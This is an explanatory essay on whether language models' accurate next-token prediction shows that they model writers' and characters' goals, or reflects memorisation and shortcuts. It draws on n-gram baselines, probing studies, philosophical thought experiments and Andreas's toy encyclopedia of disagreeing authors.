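# Whether language models understand or only memorise: what accurate prediction of text shows about modelling people's goals

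## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Sometimes the next word completes a well-known phrase. "Every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, continues with "way". In other sentences, the next word depends on what somebody wants. "There were two buses at the stop, one for the coast and one for the mountains. Marta longed to see the sea, so she boarded the bus for the" continues with "coast". If Marta had been sick of the sea, the word would be "mountains". Researchers disagree about whether a correct prediction in Marta's case shows that the model represents her wish, or only that it has learned which words tend to appear together.

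### Next-token prediction and its scores

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, a model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more probable. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with Tolstoy's line about unhappy families. Training on that line makes "way" more probable after "in its own". A model trained only in this way is called a base model. Companies turn base models into chatbots through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, a method that rewards some outputs over others.

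Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable token is the one that came next. Chance is the accuracy of guessing uniformly at random among all tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so chance is 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%. This is a very low baseline, since a program that answered "the" at every position would score far higher.

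Log loss takes account of the probabilities themselves. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 costs 0.11 nats, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs 4.6. Uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens costs 10.8 nats at every position.

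Neither score measures insight into people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had sixty people guess random passages of web text one token at a time, and showed them the right answer after each guess. The players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, reached 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model over a thousand times smaller, scored higher than every player. Practice hardly helped the players, as the seven who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, though they could not say why. GPT-Neo-125M's lead over the players is not evidence of greater insight into what people want. Most of it presumably came from spelling, grammar, set phrases and an exact record of how often each token occurs.

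### From good prediction to a model of the writer

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that a model good at predicting the next token must understand the reality that produced the text. He said that this reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a system could deduce them from next-token prediction. Simplified, the argument is that the model predicts text far better than chance, people with goals wrote the text, and therefore the model represents their goals.

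Both premises are true, and the conclusion does not follow, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same correct word:

- Memorisation is predicting by recalling training text that matches the present context. It is enough for Tolstoy's line. It has nothing to offer on a sentence about Marta that nobody had written before.
- A shortcut is a superficial cue that predicts the right answer in the data without the reasoning or state that produced it. "Sea" and "coast" appear together in a great many texts, so a predictor that picks the destination most closely associated with a nearby word will write "coast", whatever Marta wants.
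- An agent model is an internal state that stands for someone's beliefs or goals and that the system uses to predict what this person says or does. A predictor with such a state writes "coast" because Marta wants the sea.

Shortcuts of this sort have misled researchers before. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two cases involving BERT, a Google language model. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension until Niven and Kao added examples that negated one piece of each original. Its score then fell to the level of random guessing. McCoy and colleagues studied a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and traced BERT's success to words and phrases that the two sentences shared. On a dataset they built so that this cue would fail, BERT did much worse than random guessing.

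An overall score can also hide the difference between mechanisms. Suppose that one token in 200 depends on what somebody wants, and that an agent model gets 90% of those tokens right while a shortcut gets 60%. Top-1 accuracy over the whole text would then differ by 0.15 percentage points, which is less than the 0.9-point margin of error that Shlegeris and colleagues report for the models they measured on a thousand passages.

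The argument is stronger in the form Sutskever gave it, which is about predicting "well enough". A latent variable is something that shaped a text but is not written in it, such as the writer's aim. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) relay an argument by Jacob Andreas that any single document tends to reflect the consistent perspective of its writer, so the most efficient way to compress a large collection of documents may involve encoding their writers' beliefs and communicative intentions. This is a reason to expect agent models, but it doesn't guarantee them, because training rewards whatever lowers the loss, and an agent model lowers it only at tokens that recall and shortcuts get wrong. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the nature of a trained model as an open question, and the candidates it lists include a loose collection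 of heuristics and a predictive model of the world.

### From the training task to an empty model

Other authors argue the opposite, that a language model contains no model of any person because it learned only to predict tokens. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) includes the argument that, since training concerns only tokens, any implicit beliefs in the model would be about statistical correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention would be to predict the missing token.

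This confuses what training rewards with how a model earns the reward. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that training does not directly select for a representation of the world, but they argue that models form one anyway as a means to prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the similar point that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares training with evolution. Natural selection shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person who does a sum is thinking about the sum. The analogy is fair, but it only leaves open the possibility that a model represents the world, and researchers have to look inside a given model to find out what it has learned.

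Researchers use two tools to study a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given property from the activations. A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the list of activations and the weights w and offset b are learned from labelled examples. A positive result indicates that the property is present. The second tool is an intervention, in which researchers change an activation and observe whether the output changes as predicted.

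The clearest evidence that a model trained only to predict sequences can also represent what they describe comes from the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. The researchers left out of training every game that followed one particular opening, a quarter of the possible games, and the model produced legal moves in those games too. They then used probes to read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with error rates as low as 1.7%. When they altered the activations to change a disc's colour in the model's representation of the board, its moves became legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

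The last step matters most. As Beckmann and Queloz note, any system that learns to predict the products of a complex process will have internal variables that correlate with parts of that process, and a probe may find one that the system never uses. They count a state as a representation only if it plays a causal role in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Othello-GPT's internal state for the board meets this criterion. This result shows that prediction training can produce a model of something unstated, but not that it produces models of people, because no list of words determines a person's wishes as exactly as the moves determine the board position.

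### Four claims that the word "understanding" covers

Much of the dispute comes from running together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In Marta's case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model generalises beyond its training text | It completes new sentences about new travellers | Accuracy on text kept out of training |
| It represents a goal | Some internal state differs according to whether Marta longs for the sea or is sick of it | A probe that reads her wish on new sentences |
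| It uses that representation | Changing this state turns "coast" into "mountains" | An intervention |
| It has the goal itself | The model, and not only Marta, is after something | Disputed |

None of these claims implies the next. Shlegeris and colleagues found that GPT-Neo-125M had a top-1 accuracy of 48.1% on a sample of its training collection and 48.3% on passages held out from it. The similar scores show that the model generalises to new text, but not that it models people's goals.

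Finding a representation in a model is also not enough to show that the model relies on it. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a code-writing model prompts that listed two to four small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They singled out 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They used the output of these heads at the indentation before each task's code to obtain a description of the coming task. Another language model judged these descriptions correct over 90% of the time, counting partial matches. When they transplanted the output into a prompt in a different programming language, it triggered the same operation in about 87% of cases. Yet when they cut the 122 heads off from the prompt and the code, the model still did the tasks about as well as before. Its performance dropped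 sharply only when they cut off 250 heads. An internal state can therefore reveal the coming task and influence the output even though the model has other ways to produce the same result. The prompts also stated the tasks explicitly, which makes identifying them easier than inferring a wish that a character never states.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the word "understanding" has no agreed definition, and writers use it to make different claims. Sutskever thinks sufficiently good prediction implies understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites Mitchell and Krakauer, who define understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, and concepts as internal models of the outside world and of the self. Their definition therefore requires representation. Beckmann and Queloz also require the model to use what it represents. *The Outputs of Large Language Models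 are Meaningless*, which is about meaning, sets the strictest requirement, that the system have communicative intentions of its own. Whether a chatbot has goals, as opposed to representing somebody's, is a separate question.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller take a stricter view than most, holding that training on text alone cannot in principle yield understanding. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that match an expression e with a communicative intent i, which is what a speaker uses e to convey. They define understanding as recovering i from e. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. A training text contains only expressions, so in their view a learner has no way to work out the intents.

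Their thought experiment puts two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands connected by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to write this when A mentioned ropes and nails. A supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks A and she begs for help making a weapon from sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

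Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not keep up the pretence however much text it saw, because people constantly form new intents and it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and answer. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that a learner without meaning can only memorise. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a counterexample. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised the training sums, getting nearly all of them right but doing poorly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%. The researchers examined its internal workings and found that, instead of relying on memorised answers, it now converted numbers into angles and added rotations on a circle, a procedure that also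 works for sums outside the training data.

Bender and Koller's point about reference still holds, since no procedure for arranging words can pick out a coconut from a row of objects. But they make a concession that limits what this implies for goals. They allow that a collection of Java programs may include tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognise these tests could learn some of what the programs do. Similarly, novels and news reports regularly state what a person wanted and then what that person did. A model could learn that connection from text and use it to predict Marta's choice without any contact with the sea.

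### Degrees of understanding, and a rule for evidence

Beckmann and Queloz replace the yes-or-no question with three tiers of understanding. Conceptual understanding means that one internal feature connects many descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts and keeps those facts up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding replaces many memorised cases with a compact procedure, as in the clock arithmetic. The tiers classify mechanisms rather than whole models. They are not specific to goals, but an agent model could belong to any of the three.

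Beckmann and Queloz also argue that broad success in behaviour cannot reveal which mechanism was at work, a warning that matters more here than the tiers. A large model's output is the joint product of many mechanisms, from verbatim recall to general procedures. Even Othello-GPT appears to rely less on its internal board in the last moves of a game, when simpler rules of thumb will do. The warning applies directly to research into theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rates the behavioural evidence for theory of mind in language models as extensive, but the evidence from probes and interventions as sparse.

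What a result is worth depends on what the rival explanations led one to expect. Let A be the hypothesis that an agent model produced the prediction, R a rival such as recall or a particular shortcut, and E the result. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives

P(A | E) / P(R | E) = [P(A) / P(R)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | R)].

The last ratio is the strength of the evidence. If an agent model and the association of "sea" with "coast" would each produce "coast" with probability 0.95 in the original sentence about Marta, the ratio is 1 and the correct answer favours neither explanation. If Marta is instead sick of the sea, an agent model might produce "mountains" with probability 0.9 and the word association with probability 0.2. Recall, with no matching text, would give each of the two destinations probability 0.5. "Mountains" would then favour the agent model by 4.5 to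 1 over the association, but by only 1.8 to 1 over recall. Five such sentences, if independent, would raise the ratio over recall to about 19 to 1.

These ratios compare an agent model only with the alternatives that somebody has thought of. A slightly better shortcut, which picks the other destination whenever "sick of" comes before a word, also predicts "mountains", so the altered sentence gives as little evidence for an agent model over that shortcut as the original did. A result favours an agent model only to the extent that recall and shortcuts made that result less likely.

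## The baseline: a predictor that only matches recent words

Researchers can build an n-gram model, one rival to an agent model, in full and measure how well it predicts real text. It predicts the next token only by counting how often each token followed the last n−1 tokens in its training text. Its score therefore shows how much of next-token prediction requires no representation of a writer, a character or a wish.

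### Counting what came next

Let C(s) be the number of times a string of tokens s occurs in the training text. An n-gram model gives the next token xₜ the probability

p(xₜ | xₜ₋ₙ₊₁ … xₜ₋₁) = C(xₜ₋ₙ₊₁ … xₜ₋₁ xₜ) / C(xₜ₋ₙ₊₁ … xₜ₋₁).

Suppose the training text consists of five sentences, with each word as one token and capitals ignored:

- She boarded the bus for the coast.
- He boarded the bus for the coast.
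- They took the bus for the mountains.
- She packed a coat for the mountains.
- He packed a coat for the mountains.

"For the" occurs five times, three times before "mountains" and twice before "coast". A 3-gram model uses only these two words as context, so it gives "mountains" a probability of 3/5. A 4-gram model uses "bus for the", which occurs three times, and gives "coast" 2/3. A longer context usually makes the prediction sharper, but long contexts soon stop appearing in the training text. The sentence about Marta ends "so she boarded the bus for the". An 8-gram model would have to match all seven of these words, but the sequence never occurs in the five sentences, so the formula gives 0/0. Even when the context occurs, any word that never follows it in the training text, such as "airport", gets a probability of zero, and the log loss is infinite if that word comes next.

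The traditional remedy is back-off, which shortens the context until the count in the numerator is above zero. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) used a variant with no limit on n. Their ∞-gram model finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the corpus, then counts the tokens that follow it there. It stops shortening the context as soon as it finds a match, even if some continuations then get a probability of zero. Because the model uses the same context for every possible next token, the probabilities add up to one without further correction.

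In the example, the longest match is "she boarded the bus for the", six words long, and its only continuation is "coast". Liu and colleagues call the length of the match plus one the effective n, which here is 7. The model gives "coast" a probability of 1 whether Marta longs to see the sea or is sick of it, because the six words it matches are the same. The two versions of her sentence share their last ten tokens, counting the comma, so every n-gram model with n up to 11 makes the same prediction for both, whatever text it learned from.

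A table of all 5-grams in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and a table of longer strings would need far more. Liu and colleagues instead built a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last occurrences and calculates the count from the distance between them, usually within 20 milliseconds.

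### How far counting gets

Liu and colleagues used the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test data, since the model could otherwise have scored well by copying from the same document, and were left with 360 billion tokens. They ran the model on 50 held-out documents from each part of the collection, cut to 1,024 tokens each, and counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. This slightly understates top-1 accuracy, because the most probable token can have a probability below one half.

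The 5-gram model was right 29% of the time and the ∞-gram model 47%. Where the ∞-gram model's effective n was 16 or more, its accuracy exceeded 75%. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so 29% is about 9,000 times the accuracy of random guessing. People also scored 29% in the guessing game described in the previous section, but on different text and under a different scoring rule.

No part of such a model represents a goal. The counts do carry traces of what people want. For example, "coast" may often follow "bus for the" because many travellers wanted to go there. But the model applies the same counts to every traveller. It has no state for Marta that a researcher could change to make it predict her actions as if she were tired of the sea.

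Most of the correct predictions came from positions where the longest match had only one continuation in the corpus. More than half of all positions were like this, and the continuation was right 75% of the time, so they account for at least 37.5 of the 47 percentage points of accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that the model was often good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases such as "born in", and names that had already begun, as in "Trinity College". It was not very good at predicting the first token of a name, which takes factual knowledge.

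Neural networks and counting also succeed on partly different tokens. Liu and colleagues mixed the probabilities of the ∞-gram model with those of GPT-J, a network with 6.7 billion weights. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the log loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. Mixing lowered perplexity from 6.25 for GPT-J alone to 5.75, even though GPT-J had been trained on the same collection that supplied the counts, so the network had evidently not stored everything that exact counting can provide. However, the mixture was no better at writing. In preliminary experiments, the ∞-gram model sometimes predicted a completely irrelevant token, and the text then drifted off topic.

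### Rules chosen after the fact

A neural network might still be doing something close to counting. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how closely simple counts can reproduce the predictions of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. He trained one with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-4. Each of his counting rules looks at up to seven recent tokens and keeps each token, drops it or lets any token replace it. After "the tired dog", for instance, one rule counts which words followed "the", then any word, then "dog".

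With seven tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules. At each position in a set of new stories, Nguyen compared every rule's probabilities with the transformer's and picked the closest rule. That rule and the transformer had the same top choice in 79% of cases. For a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

These percentages depend on picking the rule after seeing the transformer's answer. For comparison, Nguyen also tested a single back-off rule fixed in advance, which always uses the longest match within the permitted context. Its agreement with the transformer on children's stories levelled off early:

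| Tokens of context allowed | Best rule, picked afterwards | Back-off rule, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 78.9% | 56.7% |

On Wikipedia the fixed rule reached only 43.9%. Nguyen calls his result a description of the transformer, not an explanation, because it doesn't predict which rule will fit where. He also points out that a large enough set of rules would agree with the transformer trivially. If the set had one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each always predicting that token, the best rule would match every time. To check that his result wasn't trivial in this way, he measured how much the rules' full probabilities differed from the transformer's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance to the best rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so rules that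 used more context fit better, though still far from perfectly.

In the example of the five sentences about buses and coats, the rule that matches "for the" predicts "mountains", and the rule that matches "bus for the" predicts "coast". If a transformer predicts "coast" when Marta longs for the sea and "mountains" when she is sick of it, its prediction matches one of these rules each time. But the rules do not explain why the prediction changes with her wish. A high rate of agreement with such rules is therefore equally compatible with an agent model inside the transformer and with a shortcut.

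Counting can sometimes predict an action from a stated preference. One of Nguyen's held-out stories contains the words "Roxy loved to climb" and continues "She climbed". After "She", the transformer's top prediction was "would". Nguyen's procedure selected a rule that counted what came next in the training stories after "loved to climb", followed by any one token and then "She". The rule's top prediction was "climb", which was correct. The preference and the action were close enough together for a match on literal words to connect them.

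Nguyen also followed the transformer through training. Early on, its predictions grew closer to those of short rules. Later they moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer but kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven. He thinks the strongest current models clearly go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of a request for a rhyming thirty-line poem.

### Short context is not memorisation

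Much larger models than Nguyen's also often need little of the preceding text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much they need, using three open models with seven or eight billion weights and six kinds of document, including news articles, meeting transcripts and book chapters. For each position, they hid all but the last few dozen tokens, then gradually uncovered more until the actual next token became the model's top choice and led the runner-up by at least 0.2 in probability. In 75–80% of the sequences, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in documents thousands of tokens long.

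This result has two large limitations. Vakilian and colleagues kept only positions where the model, given the full text, was correct and confident. That excludes every token the model got wrong, including any that depended on an aim from an earlier chapter that it failed to take into account. Their shortest window was 32 tokens, so they could not distinguish a token that needs two words of context from one that needs thirty.

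Another measure ignores the actual next token and counts a short context as enough when the model's whole probability distribution is close to the one it gives with the full text. Short contexts are enough much less often by this measure. For LLaMA-3 on government reports, the share of sequences for which 96 tokens were enough fell from 75% to 36%. For Wikipedia articles and a limit of 64 tokens, it fell from 78% to 32%. Earlier text often changes how likely the alternatives are even when the top choice stays the same.

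Some evidence suggests that models make too little use of distant text. Vakilian and colleagues compared a model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from only the last 32 tokens. When the two differed enough, they further raised the probability of the tokens that the full text had made more likely. On questions about long stories, this improved the answers of LLaMA-3 with eight billion weights from 24.0 to 32.0 on F1, a score out of 100 for the overlap in words with a reference answer.

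None of this is evidence that models predict by recalling their training text. A context of 96 tokens is long enough to convey a person's goal. The whole passage about Marta, including the two buses and her longing for the sea, is 29 words long. Most stretches of 96 tokens are also new. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the median effective n was 7 and the mean 9.1, so the longest match averaged 8.1 tokens. At most 8.1/96, or 8.4%, of positions can therefore have had a match of 96 tokens or longer. For the rest, the corpus did not contain the 96-token passage, so a model that predicts correctly there must generalise, whether through a shortcut or an agent model.

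### How averages hide goals

Total accuracy can hide whether a model keeps track of people's goals. Suppose 2% of tokens depend on what somebody wants, and a model that tracks goals predicts 60% of these correctly, while one that ignores goals predicts 20%. If both predict 55% of all other tokens correctly, their total accuracies are 55.1% and 54.3%, a difference of only 0.8 percentage points.

Ordinary improvements raise accuracy by more than this gap. When Nguyen enlarged his Wikipedia model from 160 million weights to 420 million and then 1.4 billion, its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 52.3% and then 54.9%. Each gain was about three times the goal-tracking model's advantage in the example. A model that doesn't track goals would have the higher overall accuracy if it became one percentage point better at the other 98% of tokens, perhaps by spelling rare names better.

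Log loss has the same problem. If the goal-tracking model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 where the goal-blind model gives it 0.2, its loss is lower by ln 3, or 1.1 nats, on each goal-dependent token. Only 2% of tokens depend on goals, so the difference averages 0.022 nats per token over the whole text. But in a corpus of 360 billion tokens, 2% is 7.2 billion, and at each of these training would still favour weights that make the right token more probable. The averages don't show these gains, or those of a predictor that infers the author of a text, which the next section covers.

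Researchers can fix this by scoring the goal-dependent tokens separately, which also takes far less data. If they test each model on its own random sample, they would need about 31,000 tokens per model for a difference of 0.8 points in the total score to reach twice its standard error, the usual size of chance fluctuations. With only 25 goal-dependent tokens per model, they would expect 5 correct answers from one and 15 from the other, a gap of more than three standard errors. This gap also has fewer possible explanations than a gap in the total, which could come from tokens unrelated to goals, however precisely it is measured. A shortcut such as the one in Roxy's story could still explain a gap on the goal-dependent tokens.

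### Block's look-up table

A complete enough table would pass even the test on selected tokens. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations purely by looking up replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When somebody types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the reply that follows. After the person's second line, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. It would converse as sensibly as a person for an hour, but the programmers would have done all the thinking.

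Block used the machine to defend what he called psychologism, the doctrine that the intelligence of behaviour depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent. A text-prediction version of his machine would be an ∞-gram model whose corpus contains every sensible text. It would write "coast" when Marta longs for the sea and "mountains" when she is sick of it, because both passages would be in the corpus. No behavioural test would show that it was only matching text.

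The standard reply is that nobody could build this machine, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.59 for Llama-2 with 70 billion weights, which means its uncertainty at a typical position was equivalent to a choice among 4.59 equally likely tokens. By this rough measure, a 96-token passage has 4.59⁹⁶, or about 10⁶³, plausible versions. Even a 20-token passage has more plausible versions than there are tokens in the largest corpus they indexed, which has 5 trillion (5 × 10¹²).

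Block accepted that the machine was not feasible. He was arguing against defining intelligence by behaviour alone, so the machine only had to be logically possible. Feasibility does matter when explaining how an existing model works. An actual network has a limited number of weights and learned from a limited amount of text, so it cannot contain Block's table, and its success on many new passages is evidence against the explanation that it only recalls text.

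The combinatorial explosion rules out a lookup table, but it does not rule out shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptical view that treats language models as real-world approximations of Block's machine. On this view, the models rely on n-gram statistics or, at best, on a wider range of heuristics based on shallow correlations. Such heuristics take up very little memory, because a single rule, such as picking the destination most closely associated with a nearby word, covers an unlimited number of sentences about travellers. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that this milder scepticism is still part of the debate, and they contrast it with attributing human-like capacities to the models.

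### Problems that nobody had solved

With ordinary text, it is hard to be certain that the training data didn't contain an answer or a close paraphrase of it. Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, presents a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such problems, selected them from 652 unsolved ones for their significance and difficulty. An AI system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

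Each system had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours by finding a counterexample, and proved another in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five.

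None of the 68 problems had a known solution as of August 2026. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists June 2026 as the latest training cutoff that developers have published for the tested models, so the systems could not have learned the solutions from their training data. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Later models may have seen these solutions, so Epoch AI proposes excluding any problem solved before a model's training cutoff.

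If the systems worked by pure recall, the probability of a correct proof would be practically zero, so two proofs are enough to reject that hypothesis for GPT-6 Astra. The proofs draw on known results, and the systems could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so recall and searching no doubt supplied many of the steps. But no paper contained the complete argument, and combining known steps into a new proof is not memorisation as defined here. The many failed attempts are also consistent with generalisation, since a system can generalise and still fail at most problems that mathematicians have been unable to solve.

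These proofs are almost no evidence about whether language models represent people's goals. Whether a conjecture about numbers is true doesn't depend on what anybody wants, so a system that represents people's wishes has no evident advantage over one that doesn't, and the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses stays close to 1. The proofs also didn't come from a base model. OpenAI had post-trained GPT-6 Astra, and during the test the model could run programs, check its drafts in Lean and try again for hours. Its success therefore cannot show what next-token prediction alone teaches a model about mathematics or people.

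## A toy encyclopedia written by authors who disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model can better predict the rest of a document by inferring from the text so far what kind of person wrote it, because a writer's beliefs rarely change halfway through. To demonstrate this on a small scale, he trained a network on an artificial encyclopedia whose authors held different beliefs.

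### From beliefs to text and back

Andreas takes his picture of a writer from the belief-desire-intention model, which he credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman. A person has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D, which rank the states that it might be in later. Beliefs and desires together lead to an intention I, such as the intention to tell somebody something, and the intention leads to an utterance U. With "~" for "drawn at random from", a corpus comes about like this:

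(B, D) ~ p(B, D), then I ~ p(I | B, D), then U ~ p(U | I).

The training text contains only utterances, so the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them are latent variables. They still affect the text, because they make distant parts of a document depend on each other. Andreas gives the example of a text beginning "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". A plausible continuation has to fit the other beliefs of someone who thinks rutabagas have feelings, even though the claim is false and presumably rare in the training data.

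He claims that the language models of 2022, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of other people the text mentions. He also claims that these representations then influence what the models write, much as a person's state of mind influences what the person says.

Examples from ordinary language are suggestive but hard to interpret. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a passage in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When he described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When he wrote that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect. An agent model would explain the difference, but so would a shortcut, since "physicist" tends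 to appear near correct physics and "never seen" near wrong guesses. In an artificial world, the researcher at least knows who wrote each document and what that author believed.

### The prediction as a sum over authors

If a stands for a type of author, the probability of the next statement is

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σₐ P(a | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) × p(xₜ | a, x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

For each type, the sum multiplies the probability that this type wrote the text so far by the probability that it would write xₜ next. After each statement, Bayes' theorem shifts weight towards the types more likely to write it. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the same sum for a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A few Reddit-style sentences could raise the weight on Reddit enough for the model to continue in that style. The sum also works for characters. If a story has not revealed where Marta wants to go, the variable a can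 stand for her possible wishes.

This equation is a law of probability. It holds for any corpus and any way of sorting its writers into types, so it cannot show that a network calculates the two factors and multiplies them. A network might calculate the same total in another way.

### What Andreas's network learned

Andreas's encyclopedia consists of simple statements such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. The three types are equally common. A single author writes each article by listing statements he or she believes.

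He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and used them to train an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and carries information from earlier tokens in a hidden state, here a list of 512 numbers. The articles had markers for their beginning and end but no information about the author.

Andreas then had the network write articles. 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. The articles contradicted one another, as the training articles did, but most kept to one coherent set of beliefs. To find out whether the network represented the author, Andreas trained a linear probe on its hidden state at the fifth token of each article. On new articles, the probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

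To intervene on the network, he averaged its representations of A-type articles and started it from this average. It then generated A-type statements 89% of the time and O-type statements the rest of the time, although he had not trained it to respond to this kind of input. The result supports his claim about influence because it shows that information in the hidden state affects the output in the expected direction.

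### Equal accuracy with unequal log loss

A simplified version of the encyclopedia illustrates what we would expect if rival explanations were true. Suppose A and B are equally large and have no statements in common, authors pick statements at random and may repeat them, and the three types of author are equally common. The task is to guess whether the next statement will come from A or B.

Suppose a predictor is given only the last statement. If that statement came from A, its author is A-type with probability 2/3 and O-type with probability 1/3. An A-type author always writes the next statement from A, and an O-type author does so half the time. The predictor therefore guesses "A", and is right with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

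A predictor that uses the whole article to infer the author's type does no better. It always predicts the statements of A-type and B-type authors correctly, and they write 2/3 of the articles. It is right half the time about O-type authors, who in effect toss a coin before each statement, so its overall accuracy is again 5/6. Identifying an O-type author lets it assign its guesses the correct probability of 1/2, but doesn't make them correct more often.

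Log loss does reflect this knowledge. At the tenth statement, the predictor that uses only the last statement always gives its guess a probability of 5/6, and its average loss is 0.45 nats. The predictor that infers the author gives a set a probability of 1025/1026 if all nine earlier statements came from it, and gives each set 1/2 if both have appeared. Its average loss is 0.24 nats, close to the 0.23 nats of a predictor that is given the author's identity.

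The two predictors would also write different articles. One that sees only the last statement stays with the same set with probability 5/6 at each of nine steps, so only (5/6)⁹, or 19%, of its articles would keep to a single set throughout. The table adds predictors that see the last two or the last five statements:

| Statements the predictor sees | Accuracy | Log loss at the tenth statement | Generated articles that keep to one set |
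|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 83.3% | 0.45 | 19% |
| Last two | 83.3% | 0.39 | 36% |
| Last five | 83.3% | 0.27 | 64% |
| All nine | 83.3% | 0.24 | 67% |

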